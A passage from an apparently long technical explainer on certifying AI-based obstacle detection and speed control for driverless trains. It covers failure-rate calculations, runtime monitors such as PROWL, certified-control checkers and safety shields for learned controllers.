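| One module with two channels | 0.04² = 0.16% | 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Three modules | 0.0016³ ≈ 4 × 10⁻⁹ | 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Limit used in the study | 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁷ |

The original paper gives a rate of about 6 × 10⁻⁵ per hour for a single module. *A Stochastic Approach to Classification Error Estimates in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Peleska, Brüning and colleagues, 2023), a later companion report, corrects this to 1.3 × 10⁻⁴. The correction does not affect the final result, which is almost 300 times better than the limit.

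Gleirscher and colleagues conclude that the three-module design is already certifiable for these trains, even if all its sensors are cameras. This conclusion depends on the three modules being independent. The companion report also excludes freight trains carrying dangerous goods that could harm the environment in a collision, and requires a driver on board those trains.

Any one of the six channels can stop the train, so the design strongly favours safety. Peleska and colleagues say that false alarms affect only availability, but their worked example does not include a false-alarm rate. Their model runs ten processing cycles per second, or 36,000 per hour. If each channel raised a false alarm once in a million cycles, it would do so about every 28 hours, and the six together could stop the train about every five hours.

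### Estimating what a neural network still misses

The second step of the analysis requires a miss rate for the neural network. The direct way to measure this rate is to show the network many independent images of obstacles and count the misses, but this is impractical for very small rates. Gleirscher and colleagues cite an estimate that confirming an error probability of 10⁻¹² would take about 10¹³ images.

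The companion report proposes a mathematical analysis of the network's layers that sorts the possible images into equivalence classes. Roughly, two images belong to the same class if one can change gradually into the other without changing the network's result. The network recognises the obstacles in some classes and misses those in others.

Testers then draw images at random from a large collection until they have at least one from every known class. This is the coupon collector's problem, named after someone who buys packets until he has every card in a set. If class *i* turns up with probability *pᵢ*, the expected number of draws is

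E(X) = ∫₀^∞ [1 − ∏ᵢ (1 − e^(−*pᵢx*))] d*x*.

For 100 equally likely classes, the result is about 519 images. Rare classes take much longer to find.

The testers next suppose that they have overlooked a class, that it turns up with probability *pᵤ*, and that the network misses every obstacle in it. The more images they draw without finding such a class, the smaller *pᵤ* must be. The cautious estimate of the total miss rate is

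known error probability + *pᵤ*.

Adding *pᵤ* is the most useful part of the method because it makes the testers allow for kinds of obstacle they have not thought of. But they still need about 30,000 independent images to have a 95% chance of drawing at least one from a class that makes up one in 10,000. The estimate also applies only to the collection they draw from. If that collection contains no people lying between the rails, *pᵤ* does not account for them.

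### Which assumptions carry the result

At the study's encounter rate, the system can miss only about one obstacle in 830,000 and stay within the limit of 10⁻⁷ per hour. Each module misses 0.16% of obstacles, or one in 625. The hazard rate therefore exceeds the limit if all three modules share more than about one in 1,300 of their misses. Engineers call the shared portion of failures the beta factor, and for redundant hardware they commonly assume a few per cent. If the modules shared 1% of their misses, the hazard rate would be about 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, 13 times the limit.

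Correlation inside a module matters much less. If the two channels had a correlation of 0.2 but the three modules were independent, each module would miss 0.93% and the fused rate would be 6.7 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, still within the limit. But the statistical test in step 3 compares the two channels inside a module. The study relies on different training and different image recognition software for independence between modules.

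Another important assumption by Gleirscher and colleagues is that when fog, snow or a sandstorm affects both cameras, at least one channel will detect the problem. In fog, for example, successive images would look identical and contain no distinct shapes, so the module would report a failure and the train would make an emergency stop. This is plausible for dense fog, but thin fog or dusk may hide a person 300 metres away while leaving plenty of other shapes visible.

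In *Evidence of Absence*, the measure of camera misses for a vehicle straight ahead rose from 0.04 in clean images, the same as the freight study's assumption, to 0.97 under the harshest artificial noise. Two independent detectors with those miss rates would both miss 0.16% of vehicles in clean images and 94% in the worst ones. Between these extremes, an image may be poor enough to hide an obstacle without triggering a warning.

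The assumed encounter rate of two events a day is probably very cautious. It is more than 800 times the rate of one event in 10,000 hours used in earlier illustrations, although the study's figure includes degraded data. At the lower rate, a single module would miss 1.6 × 10⁻⁷ obstacles per hour and almost meet the limit without the other two modules.

Gleirscher and colleagues acknowledge that EN 50129 accepts redundancy as a way to achieve a fail-safe design only for random hardware faults. A weakness that a network has learned is a systematic fault, and ANSI/UL 4600 allows their failure model to include such faults. Yet they use an EN 50129 rule to argue that the design need not detect triple faults. An assessor could reasonably ask why that rule should apply when most of the failures come from perception.

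### Can anyone measure independence?

The test in step 3 identifies the pixels responsible for each channel's result, then uses a standard chi-squared test to check the two sets of pixels for statistical dependence. It does not count joint misses. In the companion report's example, one channel recognises a car on the track by its wheels and the other by its radiator grille. If the reasons for the results are independent, the researchers infer that the errors are independent too.

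The features that two detection channels rely on are weak evidence of whether the channels will miss the same obstacles. Channels that rely on different features, such as a car's wheels and its grille, can still miss the same car if snow covers both. Two good detectors will also both tend to select pixels on the obstacle, which makes their explanations dependent even if their errors are not. If a test finds no dependence, the sample may have been too small.

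Counting joint misses is more direct, and it is feasible for two channels. If each channel misses 4% of obstacles, 1,000 independent encounters should produce between one and two joint misses if the channels are independent and about nine if their correlation is 0.2, a difference testers can probably detect. Counting is not feasible for the complete freight design, because showing with 95% confidence that fewer than one obstacle in 830,000 is missed by all three modules would take about 2.5 million encounters without a joint miss.

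*Robust Task-Aware State Estimation from Pre-trained Perception* (2026) offers partial evidence from robotics. It simulated perception errors with a shared cause and gave them to a robot's estimator that treated the errors as independent. A method that kept a set of possible situations still worked, but the set grew to as much as 4.6 times the necessary size. Methods that chose a single situation failed. For a train, a larger set would cause more unnecessary braking.

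*Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (2026) sets aside part of the permitted risk for situations in which detection cannot succeed. Railway developers could do the same. If the permitted miss rate were 1% in total, they might reserve 0.4 percentage points for encounters in which every channel is blind, then test whether the system stays within 0.6% in all other conditions. They would still need to know how often every channel is blind.

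None of these papers measures how often a railway camera and lidar miss the same obstacle. A developer needs that number for each combination of channels, and it will vary with weather, distance and type of obstacle.

### From a slow freight train to a regional passenger train

Peleska and colleagues do not extend their conclusion to fast passenger trains. They think it is not yet feasible to show convincingly that a high-speed GoA4 passenger train is safe, whatever its control design, because there is no experimental evidence for obstacle detection above 120 km/h. Many regional trains run faster than that on parts of their route.

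Higher speed also makes the channels' failures more correlated. A train travelling at 160 km/h needs nearly 1,000 metres to stop. At that distance, a person covers few pixels in the camera image and reflects few lidar pulses, so both channels become less reliable at the same time.

A collision that endangers passengers may also require a stricter limit. European law sets a limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour for failures that could kill several people, and the freight design's calculated rate of 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ would still meet it. But to stay within that limit at the study's encounter rate, all six channels together could miss no more than one obstacle in 83 million, which no test could confirm. False alarms are also more serious on a passenger train, because hard braking can injure standing passengers.

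safe.trAIn's target of a 1% miss rate per obstacle leads to a very different calculation. Two channels that each miss 4% would meet it even with a correlation of 0.2, since they would both miss 0.93%. Developers can also test the combined system directly, without assuming independence, in the run of 299 encounters calculated earlier. Correlation still affects their chance of completing that run without a miss: 62% if the channels are independent, but only 6% if the correlation is 0.2.

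## How can the train tell that its perception is unreliable?

If fog or darkness blinds every detector at once, the perception system reports no obstacle, just as it would on an empty line. The train therefore needs monitors that look for signs that perception is unreliable. If a monitor establishes that the light is too poor for the camera to detect a person in a dark coat, the train can slow down before anyone is in danger, even if the monitor can't detect such a person itself.

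The benefit depends on how many of the detectors' misses come with a timely alarm. If the detectors miss 4% of obstacles and the monitor covers a share *c* of those misses, the train fails to react to

4% × (1 − *c*)

of obstacles. Meeting safe.trAIn's 1% target would require *c* to be at least 75%. An alarm that comes too late to slow the train doesn't count, and an operator would soon switch off a monitor that kept stopping trains for no reason.

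The table sorts monitors by what they check. The alarms and responses are illustrative.

| What the monitor checks | Example of an alarm | Reasonable first response |
|---|---|---|
| Operating conditions | Fog has cut visibility to 150 metres | Slow to a speed from which the train can stop within that distance |
| Sensors and computers | A camera has sent the same image twice | Stop using that camera, and slow down if the other sensors cannot replace it |
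| Input | An object resembles nothing on the list of known objects | Treat it as an obstacle if it is in the train's path |
| Stated uncertainty | The camera path is undecided about a dark patch between the rails | Give the camera less weight in fusion and slow down until another sensor settles the matter |
| Output | A person disappears from the environment model between two images | Keep the person in the model until a sensor shows that the space is clear |

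### Operating conditions and equipment

An ODD monitor compares current conditions with the limits in the specification. Conventional sources supply many of the values, such as speed, position, temperature and time of day. Visibility is harder to measure, but the digital map could help. If the map records the positions of the overhead line masts, the train can note how far away the camera path first detects each one. If masts normally detected at 400 metres are detected today only at 150, visibility has dropped, whatever the cause. At a deceleration of 1 m/s², the train can stop within 150 metres only from about 62 km/h or less.

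This check also tests the detector in service, where nobody marks the true positions of obstacles. But a mast is tall and stands out against the sky, so a camera path that finds every mast may still miss a person.

An ODD monitor also misses weaknesses that depend on the obstacle rather than the surroundings. In Fraunhofer's final report on its part of safe.trAIn, Weiß, Drabek and colleagues describe a way to find such weaknesses before the train enters service. Their method sorts images of pedestrians by attributes such as age and clothing, then searches for groups in which the detector performs unusually badly. They used it to identify the five weakest groups for the project's panoptic person detector. The attributes came from CLIP, a foundation model that matches images with text. CLIP performed fairly well on age and gender but poorly on posture and details of clothing. Even with perfect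 attribute labels, the method could not serve as an alarm on the train, because the system has to detect a person before it can tell whether they are crouching. The results are more useful for choosing tests and setting ODD limits.

Monitors for sensors and computers can be almost entirely conventional. Time stamps and sequence numbers reveal frozen or late images. A computer can regularly run a stored test image through the network and compare the output with the known result. It can also measure how long the network takes, because if processing slows from 50 to 500 milliseconds, a train at 60 km/h travels 7.5 metres further before it reacts.

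To detect calibration faults, the monitor must compare the camera's measurements with something of known size or direction. It can check scale using the distance between the rails. If the camera path calculates a gauge of 1,500 millimetres instead of 1,435, its distances are wrong by about 4.5%. A camera that has turned 1° sideways still gives almost the correct gauge, so the monitor must also compare the direction of the rails on straight track with the direction of travel. None of these checks detects when a working camera is sending a clear image of something the network cannot recognise.

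### Inputs unlike the training data

Meller and colleagues use "out of distribution" for a system that leaves its operational design domain (ODD), the conditions it is intended to operate in. The term more often refers to inputs unlike the training data. A train needs to check for both, because either can happen without the other. A snowy morning may be within the ODD even though the training images contain no snow, and developers may have trained the network on foggy images even though dense fog is outside the ODD.

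The train can detect unfamiliar input with an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short description and then tries to rebuild the image from it. It rebuilds unfamiliar images much less accurately than familiar ones, so a large difference between the original and the copy can serve as an alarm. *Enclosing Prototypical Variational Autoencoder for Explainable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024), a workshop paper motivated by the digitalisation of railways, combines this idea with prototypes, which are typical examples that people can inspect.

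An alarm for a whole image does not show which part is strange. To detect obstacles, the monitor has to distinguish an unknown object from unknown but harmless background. Meller and colleagues identify this as the main difficulty, because some objects appear far more often than others.

### How PROWL finds unknown objects

safe.trAIn's method for this task is PROWL, short for "prototype-based out-of-distribution detection without labels". Fraunhofer IKS, one of the two Fraunhofer institutes in the project, developed it. Sinhamahapatra, Schwaiger and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Dino*, describe a method that needs no training on railway images:

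1. **Extract features.** DINOv2, a foundation model that its developers trained on 142 million images without human labels, converts each small tile of an image into a list of numbers. Tiles that show similar things get similar lists. PROWL uses the model unchanged.
2. **Build a bank of prototypes.** Experts list the classes of object that belong in the ODD. For each class, they supply a few examples with the object's outline marked, and PROWL averages the features inside each outline. Between 5 and 20 examples per class are enough.
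3. **Compare.** PROWL measures the similarity between each part of a new image and every prototype. It provisionally assigns that part to the class with the best match.
4. **Flag poor matches.** PROWL rescales the best similarities so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest 1, and subtracts the result from 1. It flags every pixel whose score exceeds a threshold, normally 0.55.
5. **Decide object by object.** A separate program, CutLER, outlines the foreground objects without naming them. If PROWL has flagged most of the pixels inside an outline, the whole object counts as unknown.

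Suppose the similarities in an image range from 0.2 to 0.9, and one pixel has a best match of 0.4. Its score is

1 − (0.4 − 0.2) ÷ (0.9 − 0.2) ≈ 0.71,

so PROWL flags it. A pixel with a similarity of 0.6 scores 0.43 and keeps its class.

If PROWL rescales each image separately, as the formula suggests, the least familiar pixel in every image scores 1, so PROWL flags something even when the scene is entirely ordinary. The outlines in step 5 reduce this problem because a few stray pixels are not enough for PROWL to flag an object.

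### What the benchmarks measure

Sinhamahapatra and colleagues tested PROWL on images of roads, the sea and railways. Their main measure was intersection over union, which divides the area that is both flagged and truly unknown by the total area that is flagged, truly unknown or both. A perfect result is 100%.

| Test images | Unknown objects | Overlap without outlines | Overlap with outlines |
|---|---|---|---|
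| RoadAnomaly | Mostly large, anywhere in the scene | 38% | 75% |
| Fishyscapes Static | Pasted into street scenes | 39% | 65% |
| RoadObstacle | Small, on the road ahead | 7% | 49% |
| Maritime | Everything except sea and sky | 62% | 73% |
| Railway | Painted into railway scenes | 8% | 83% |

On the three road sets, a comparable method that relied on labelled training images scored 47%, 24% and 9%. But the best trained method outscored PROWL with outlines on RoadAnomaly, by 85% to 75%, on a measure that summarises precision over all thresholds.

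These are strong results for a method with no training on the scenes, but they are measured in pixels, whereas a safety case needs the share of obstacles detected and the number of false alarms per hour. When the threshold was low enough to flag 95% of the unknown pixels in RoadObstacle, PROWL also flagged 5.6% of the ordinary ones. In an image of two million pixels, that is about 110,000 pixels of harmless scenery. Some of them would fall outside the train's path, but a single patch inside it could cause a false alarm.

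PROWL did worst on RoadObstacle, the road set that most resembles the railway problem of detecting obstacles at long range. The best thresholds also differed between the road sets, so a developer could not simply reuse the settings on a new line.

The 83% for railway images needs particular caution. No public set of railway images with unknown obstacles existed, so Sinhamahapatra and colleagues made their own. They used an image generator to replace objects in existing photographs with unusual ones, and a second AI model to outline the new objects and so provide the correct answers. They note that the generator worked less well where the photograph contained no plausible object to replace. This makes it hard to produce images of an obstacle on otherwise empty track, which is the most important case for the train.

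### A shopping trolley and a signal box

The railway test used only six known classes: train car, platform, rail, fence, person and pole. A shopping trolley between the rails should match none of these, so PROWL should flag it even though the training data included no trolleys. A signal box beside the line also matches none of them, so PROWL may flag it too, even though it is a permanent fixture.

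The researchers saw the same effect with more ordinary objects. PROWL reported a car in a railway image as unknown because cars were not on the list. Without outlines, it also flagged vegetation, which explains much of the drop from 83% to 8%. Lengthening the list or ignoring anything outside the train's path reduces such false alarms.

Adding a class to the list also has a drawback, because PROWL then stops flagging that class wherever it appears. With "fence" on the list, PROWL may treat a fence panel that a storm has blown onto the track as familiar. Every listed class therefore needs another detector that reacts when an object of that class lies in the train's path. safe.trAIn has such detectors for people and cars. The conventional lidar detector would be the obvious choice for fence panels.

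PROWL can also fail on images too dark to show the foreground clearly. At dusk, it could miss the person in the dark coat for the same reason as the camera detectors it is supposed to back up.

### Uncertainty and implausible results

A neural network usually attaches a score between 0 and 1 to each detection. The score is useful as a warning only if it is calibrated, meaning that about 90% of detections scored 0.9 are correct. Many networks are overconfident, particularly with unfamiliar images. Developers can correct the scores using test data, or run several networks and treat disagreement between them as a sign of uncertainty. Networks that share a gap in their training data may still give the same wrong answer.

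Missed obstacles are another problem, because a detector scores only the objects it detects, so a missed obstacle produces no low score. The monitor therefore needs an uncertainty estimate for every part of the image, including those where the detector found nothing. A segmentation network can provide this because it classifies every pixel.

Output monitors check for results that conflict with physics, the map or other sensors. For example, a train travelling at 60 km/h covers 5 metres in 0.3 seconds. If an object appears 15 metres closer after that time, either it is approaching at 120 km/h or a measurement is wrong.

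safe.trAIn designed two monitors for the results of high-level fusion. The Late Fusion Monitor sits outside the data path and checks whether the output meets conditions that should hold after every fusion step. The High Level Supervisor sits inside the data path and checks that the object list makes sense and changes continuously. For example, a person should not be 5 metres tall or jump from one track to another between two measurements. Such rules are easy to write and test, but an obstacle that no detector has ever reported breaks none of them.

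### Certified control

In certified control, which Daniel Jackson and colleagues proposed for autonomous vehicles in 2021, the learned component sends a "certificate" containing its result and the evidence for it. A small conventional checker, which has no sensors of its own, accepts or rejects the certificate. Engineers may be able to verify the checker formally without having to verify the neural network.

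*Certified Control for Train Sign Classification* (Roßbach and Leuschel, 2023) tries this on signs for trains shunting in a yard. It uses three German signs that contain the same pair of half-discs at different angles. Sh0 means stop, while Sh1 and Wn7 permit movement. Mistaking something else for Sh1 could send a train onto a track it should not enter.

The network finds a sign and sends the checker the original image, the class of the sign and a rectangle around it. The checker cuts out the rectangle, converts it to shades of grey and traces the contours. It then looks for two contours that

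- have similar areas, within 20%
- point in similar directions
- do not overlap
- lie within 18° of the angle expected for that sign, which is 0° for Sh0, 45° for Sh1 and 90° for Wn7.

If it finds no such pair, it rejects the certificate. The check takes about 0.7 milliseconds, compared with 2 to 8 milliseconds for the network.

Roßbach and Leuschel had too few labelled photographs of these signs, so they pasted altered copies of sign images onto pictures taken from trains. The resulting 28,283 images contained 43,638 signs. They tested three sizes of the same network:

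| Network | False detections, without and with checker | Correct detections, without and with checker | Signs found, without and with checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nano | 4,597 and 2 | 25,514 and 21,714 | 58% and 50% |
| Small | 3,545 and 3 | 26,790 and 22,831 | 61% and 52% |
| Medium | 5,944 and 0 | 22,728 and 20,460 | 52% and 47% |

The checker removed all but five of about 14,000 false detections. Roßbach and Leuschel call the loss of recall minor, although the checker also rejected 10% to 15% of the correct ones. Its rules are strict enough to reject a real sign that is blurred or tilted.

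The checker could not catch signs that the network had missed, because the network sent no certificate for them. The small network missed 16,848 signs, and the checker raised that number to 20,807 by rejecting correct certificates. Roßbach and Leuschel rely on other measures for missed signs, such as systematic test cases.

The train's response to a rejected reading must also depend on the sign. If the checker rejects "proceed", the train can safely stay where it is. If the checker rejects "stop", the train should still stop, because the check would create a hazard if it caused the train to ignore the sign.

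The results come from artificial images and a Python prototype. The researchers had not yet verified the checker against its specification, the step that would provide the main benefit of certified control.

### Could a detector certify an empty track?

Certified control could also guard against missed obstacles if the train needed a certificate to continue at speed, rather than a certificate to brake. Roßbach and Leuschel mention "there are no objects on the track for 100m" as a requirement a checker might enforce. They leave obstacle detection, including tests with lidar and radar, to future work.

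One possible certificate would contain lidar points that lie on the rails and sleepers, with no large gaps between them. If a person blocked the beams, the points behind that person would be missing, and the checker would reject the certificate even if no detector had recognised the person.

The range is limited, however. If a lidar is 3 metres above the track and its rows of beams are 0.1° apart, neighbouring rows reach the ground about 1.5 metres apart at a distance of 50 metres. At 200 metres, the spacing exceeds 20 metres, and a person lying down could fit between two rows without either hitting them. Such a certificate looks more practical for shunting and other slow movements than for regional line speed.

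### What safe.trAIn could not show

The project compiled a list of 22 AI safety concerns, each of which the safety case must show to be under control. In their 2025 review, Zeller and Schnitzer report that suitable methods exist for many of them. Three of the concerns for which the project could not show this, including the gaps in corner cases and uncertainty mentioned earlier, depend on monitoring during operation:

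- **Corner cases.** The train would need a reliable way to recognise situations absent from the training data.
- **Uncertainty.** The train would need a reliable monitor for the uncertainty that remains after development, whether it comes from noisy data, gaps in what the model has learned or use outside its intended domain.
- **Data drift.** The train would need a monitor that detects, in real time, when operating conditions change or performance drops significantly. Methods exist in the literature, but the project had not applied them to its train.

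The entry on corner cases appeared a year after the paper on PROWL. Although the project already had a promising method for unknown objects, Zeller and Schnitzer still list reliable out-of-distribution detection as something the safety case lacks. Their assessment is reasonable given the benchmark results.

Data drift poses a more basic difficulty because a monitor cannot directly measure whether the detector is missing more people. A missed person who steps aside leaves no trace in the data. The monitor can easily measure whether images are becoming darker or whether PROWL is flagging more objects than last month. Masts and signals at known positions offer an indirect measure of missed detections.

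The project excluded concept drift, a change in what the detector should recognise, because people will not evolve during a train's lifetime. That is reasonable for people, but new types of road vehicle and lineside equipment will appear over the decades a train is in service, and the monitor for data drift would have to detect them.

### Who monitors the monitor?

The PROWL monitor depends on a neural network, so an assessor could ask for the same evidence about it as about the detector. Adding another learned monitor to check PROWL would raise the same issue.

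Defenders of learned monitors can argue that a monitor need not be as reliable as the detector, as long as it fails in different situations. The required sample sizes support this argument up to a point. To show with 95% confidence that a monitor covers at least 75% of the detector's misses, testers need 11 independent misses, and the monitor must raise a timely alarm for every one. If the detector misses 4% of obstacles, that takes about 275 encounters. Showing 90% coverage takes 29 such misses, or about 725 encounters.

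The reply works best when the safety case doesn't depend on the monitor. If the detectors already meet the 1% target, a monitor that fails to raise an alarm leaves the train no less safe than having no monitor, provided that the operator has not raised the speed because of it. If the detectors miss 4%, the monitor has to catch three out of every four misses to reach 1%. It is then part of the safety function and needs the level of evidence required for that role.

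Evidence is also needed that PROWL and safe.trAIn's detectors fail in different ways. PROWL has one advantage, because its features come from a general collection of images rather than the railway data that trained the detectors. But it uses the same camera as they do and has trouble in the dark. The project's detector for large obstacles also uses foundation models. If it and PROWL were built on the same model, both could overlook the same object.

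Much of this argument is unnecessary for conventional monitors, because an assessor can inspect their rules for time stamps, map positions or the angle of a half-disc and test them at their limits. It makes sense to use such rules wherever they are adequate and reserve learned monitors for unfamiliar objects, which nobody can describe in advance.

False alarms are easier to measure than missed alarms. Zeller and Schnitzer suggest running AI functions in "shadow mode", processing live data on an ordinary train without controlling it. If a monitor produced no false alarms in 300 hours of representative running, its developers could claim with 95% confidence that the true rate was below one per 100 hours. Shadow mode can also expose some misses. When the driver brakes or sounds the horn while both detector and monitor report nothing unusual, somebody should check the recording for a miss.

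## Can a learned component decide how the train drives?

After building a model of the line ahead, the train must decide how to drive. Several times a second, it must choose how much traction or braking to apply to keep to the timetable without wasting energy. Much more rarely, it must decide whether to sound the horn, slow down or stop because of an object ahead.

Machine learning could choose when the train accelerates and brakes with little added risk. ETCS limits the train's speed and the distance it may travel, so poor driving would mostly cause late arrivals, wasted electricity and uncomfortable braking. No similar limit protects against a wrong response to an obstacle.

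A learned decision about obstacles would also add its own errors to the detector's. In the earlier illustration, a detector that missed 1% of obstacles and a conventional reaction together failed in 1.01% of encounters. If a learned reaction failed in 1% of cases instead, the result would be

1 − 0.99 × 0.99 ≈ 1.99%.

### Written rules for obstacles

Present designs use conventional software, such as the APM in R2DATO and the control kernel in the freight-train study, to handle the train's reaction. The train in the AutomatedTrain demonstration also responds automatically when it detects a conflict in its path, according to Railway International's *Siemens Mobility Achieves Milestone in AutomatedTrain Rail Project*.

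The table illustrates what written rules could look like and is not an approved rule set. It builds on the zones and object lists that Meller and colleagues describe for safe.trAIn. The clearance profile is the space the train will sweep through, and the warning strip extends 2 metres on either side of it. Ordinary braking slows the train at 0.5 m/s² and emergency braking at 1 m/s², each after a one-second delay.

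| Object | Position | Distance and speed | Reaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person, large obstacle or unidentified object | Inside the clearance profile | Too close to stop with ordinary braking | Emergency braking and horn |
| Person, large obstacle or unidentified object | Inside the clearance profile | Far enough away to stop with ordinary braking | Horn and ordinary braking to a stop |
| Person, large obstacle or unidentified object | In the warning strip, moving towards the track | Any | Same as inside the clearance profile |
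| Person, large obstacle or unidentified object | In the warning strip, still or moving away | Any | Horn, and slow to 40 km/h |
| Lineside equipment at its mapped position | Outside the clearance profile | Any | None |
| Plastic bag or similar harmless object | Any | Any | None |
| Any object | Beyond the warning strip | Any | Keep tracking it |
| Any combination not listed above | Any | Any | Emergency braking |

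Suppose a person is standing between the rails 350 metres ahead. At 60 km/h, the train can stop within 294 metres using ordinary braking, so the second row applies. At 100 km/h, ordinary braking would take 799 metres, so the first row applies. Even emergency braking would take 414 metres, and the train would hit the person at about 41 km/h.

An assessor can check such rules row by row, but the rules don't capture a driver's judgement, as the fourth row shows. A stricter version would require the train to be able to stop before reaching anyone beside the track who might step in front of it. But the available distance shrinks to nothing as the train approaches, so it would have to crawl past every track worker. A fixed passing speed avoids this, but the train will then hit anyone who steps out too late for it to stop.

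A learned component that predicts whether a person is about to step out might help here. The safest design would let its predictions make the train's reaction stricter than the written rules require, but never more lenient. A false prediction would then cause an unnecessary stop, and if the component missed someone, the train would still follow the written rules.

Several of the reactions also depend on the horn. Foreste and colleagues assume that the horn is tested daily and that the train's signal confirming the horn has sounded fails less than once in a million hours. They suggest that a microphone in the perception system could replace the daily test.

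### How a simple check can contain a learned driver

In the doer-checker pattern, a learned component (the "doer") proposes an action, and a small conventional component (the "checker") tests whether the action is safe before the train carries it out. If it isn't, the checker substitutes a safe action, usually braking. Researchers also call the checker a shield, a safety filter or a safety envelope. This pattern appeals to assessors because only the checker needs to meet the safety requirements.

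Kabra, Mitsch and Platzer (2022), in *Verified Train Controllers for the Federal Railroad Administration Train Kinematics Model*, designed checks of this kind for American freight trains. In each control cycle, the software calculates how far the train would travel if it accelerated until the next cycle and then braked continuously to a halt. If *p* is the train's position and *e* is the end of its movement authority, the train may drive freely only if

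*e* − *p* > stopping distance.

The train must brake unless it could accelerate for a full cycle and still have room to stop before *e*. If it passes this check, it will still be able to brake safely at the next one, and the same reasoning applies to every later cycle. Kabra and colleagues proved that a train following this rule never passes *e*, using a theorem prover, which is software that checks each step of a mathematical proof. The proof covers every traction or braking command the train can physically carry out when it isn't required to brake, so the check can supervise unverified software.

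The calculation has to include everything that affects braking. These illustrative figures are for a train at 100 km/h that accelerates at 0.5 m/s² until the next decision and then brakes at 1 m/s²:

| Situation | Distance needed |
|---|---|
| Level track, new decision every second | 428 metres |
| 2% downhill gradient, new decision every second | 532 metres |
| Level track, new decision every 10 seconds | 840 metres |

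A checker that ignored the gradient could let the train run more than 100 metres too far. Kabra and colleagues found that every earlier proof about train motion left out at least two of four factors: gradient, curvature, resistance and the time air brakes take to build up. They also note that controllers often keep a decision in force for 10 seconds.

For the guarantee to hold, the checker needs:

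- the correct end of the permitted route and the correct speed limits
- the train's position and speed, with a known maximum error
- the weakest braking the train might achieve, allowing for gradient and brake build-up
- the longest possible delay before the next decision takes effect.

The train must also start in a state from which it can stop safely, the brakes must work when the checker applies them, and no later component may override the checker's command. These conditions place no limit on how complicated or unreliable the doer can be.

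### Learned speed control

Researchers have applied this pattern to reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to earn the highest possible score. Zhao (2023), in *How to ensure a safe control strategy*, trained neural networks to drive simulated metro trains. A network receives the train's location, speed and running time, and returns a number between −1 (full braking) and 1 (full traction). Energy use, departures from the timetable and jerky driving lower the score.

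Many earlier systems deducted points for speeding, which discourages it but doesn't rule it out, and developers only find out whether the deduction is large enough by running simulations. Zhao instead put a shield after the network. In an example with a speed limit of 120 km/h, the shield keeps the train below 119 km/h and requires it to coast between traction and braking. When the network proposes an unsafe action, a search program simulates the safe alternatives a few steps ahead and picks the one with the best expected score. Emergency braking for an obstacle would have to bypass the coasting rule, which is meant for normal driving.

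The tests covered eight sections of a metro line in Chengdu, in both directions, with two learning algorithms. None of the trains exceeded the speed limit, but punctuality was less reliable. Zhao allowed a margin of 30 seconds, but five of the 32 average running times exceeded it, and one run scheduled for 86 seconds took 136 seconds on average. Only the simulated energy figures account for energy recovered during braking, so it is unfair to compare them with the real service's figures, which are much higher in almost every case.

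A shield can also hide how poor the network is. The shield corrects every unsafe proposal, so the network never learns to avoid them. With one of the algorithms, a network trained with an ordinary shield needed between 18 and 104 corrections per run. Zhao trained an additional network on the best complete runs, including the corrected actions, and the average fell below 0.4 corrections per run.

Zhao also tried replacing the network's output with a constant command for full traction. A train can still finish its run, because the shield slows it whenever it gets too fast. On one section, the shield made 102 corrections. The shield therefore guarantees that the train does not speed, while the network determines how well the train drives within the limit. When Zhao moved a network to a section it had not been trained on, one run scheduled for 276 seconds took 1,147.

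Mingyu Lyu and Masafumi Miyatake present a newer system in *Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for Urban Railway Speed Control* (IEEE Access, March 2026). Sophia University's *Researchers develop a new reinforcement learning framework for precise, real-time, and sustainable* (2026) describes a network that retains information about earlier states of the train, which helps it allow for effects such as the delay between a traction command and the response. The network first learns from examples of expert driving and then by trial and error. A safety filter overrides commands that would break a speed limit or leave the train unable to brake in time.

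Lyu and Miyatake tested the system on simulated sections about 2 kilometres long, with gradients and changing speed limits. The system learned faster and performed better than four common reinforcement learning algorithms. Its energy use was comparable to the theoretical minimum, which the researchers calculated by dynamic programming, a conventional optimisation method. Sophia University gives no figures for energy use or for how often the filter intervened.

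The comparison with dynamic programming suggests that learning helps mainly by adapting quickly when conditions change, since a conventional method can already find the lowest energy use when conditions are known in advance. Conventional software can also supply the upper limit on speed. *Driving the future of autonomous train operation* (2025), from Europe's Rail, describes an ADM function that calculates the highest speed the train can reach without causing ETCS to intervene. A learned component could choose any speed below that.

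Zhao's controller has no input for obstacles. If somebody were standing on the track, the network would receive the same three numbers as on an empty line and might well apply full traction. An emergency brake command from the APM must therefore reach the brakes without passing through the learned controller. The checker also has to cover more than speed, because Foreste and colleagues assign SIL 2 to traction and braking control even after allowing for ETCS and the door interlock.

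### A shield that depends on perception

The German KI-LOK project tested what happens when the safety of a driving decision depends on what a neural network detects. In *Using Formal Models, Safety Shields and Certified Control to Validate AI-Based Train Systems* (2024), Gruteser, Roßbach and colleagues studied a train that had to obey signals as it moved through a shunting yard. They described the yard and the train's controller in the B method, a mathematical language that railway engineers have long used to prove properties of software. In earlier work, they had verified the controller assuming perfect perception. This time, they connected the model to a real image detector.

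At each step of the simulation, the software picked a photograph that matched the train's location and the state of the signals, and passed it to the detector. The software then either changed the surroundings, such as by switching a signal (25% probability), or moved the train forward (75%). The shield contained a map of the signals. It ignored any signal detected where the map showed none, and stopped the train if the detector found nothing where the map showed a signal. The researchers could also add the certificate checker for shunting signs described in the previous section.

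They ran each combination 500 times:

| Shield | Certificate checker | Runs without a dangerous situation | Distance travelled (model units) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 100% | 6 |
| No | All signs except stop signs | 100% | 6 |
| No | All signs | 63.2% | 221 |
| Yes | No | 82.8% | 248 |
| Yes | All signs except stop signs | 80.4% | 247 |
| Yes | All signs | 63.0% | 217 |

The perfect scores don't show that the train drives well, because the detector reported a stop signal that wasn't there and the train never got any further. The shield solved that problem, but 86 of the 500 runs still ended in a dangerous situation.

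Applying the checker to all signs in the shield more than doubled the number of dangerous runs, from 86 to 185. Gruteser and colleagues found that the detector first correctly read a signal as permission to proceed, which satisfied the shield. When the signal changed to stop, the detector recognised the change, but the checker wrongly rejected this reading and the train went past the signal. Exempting stop signs from the check brought the number of dangerous runs back to about the level without a checker. This supports the earlier point that a train should still stop if the checker rejects a "stop" reading.

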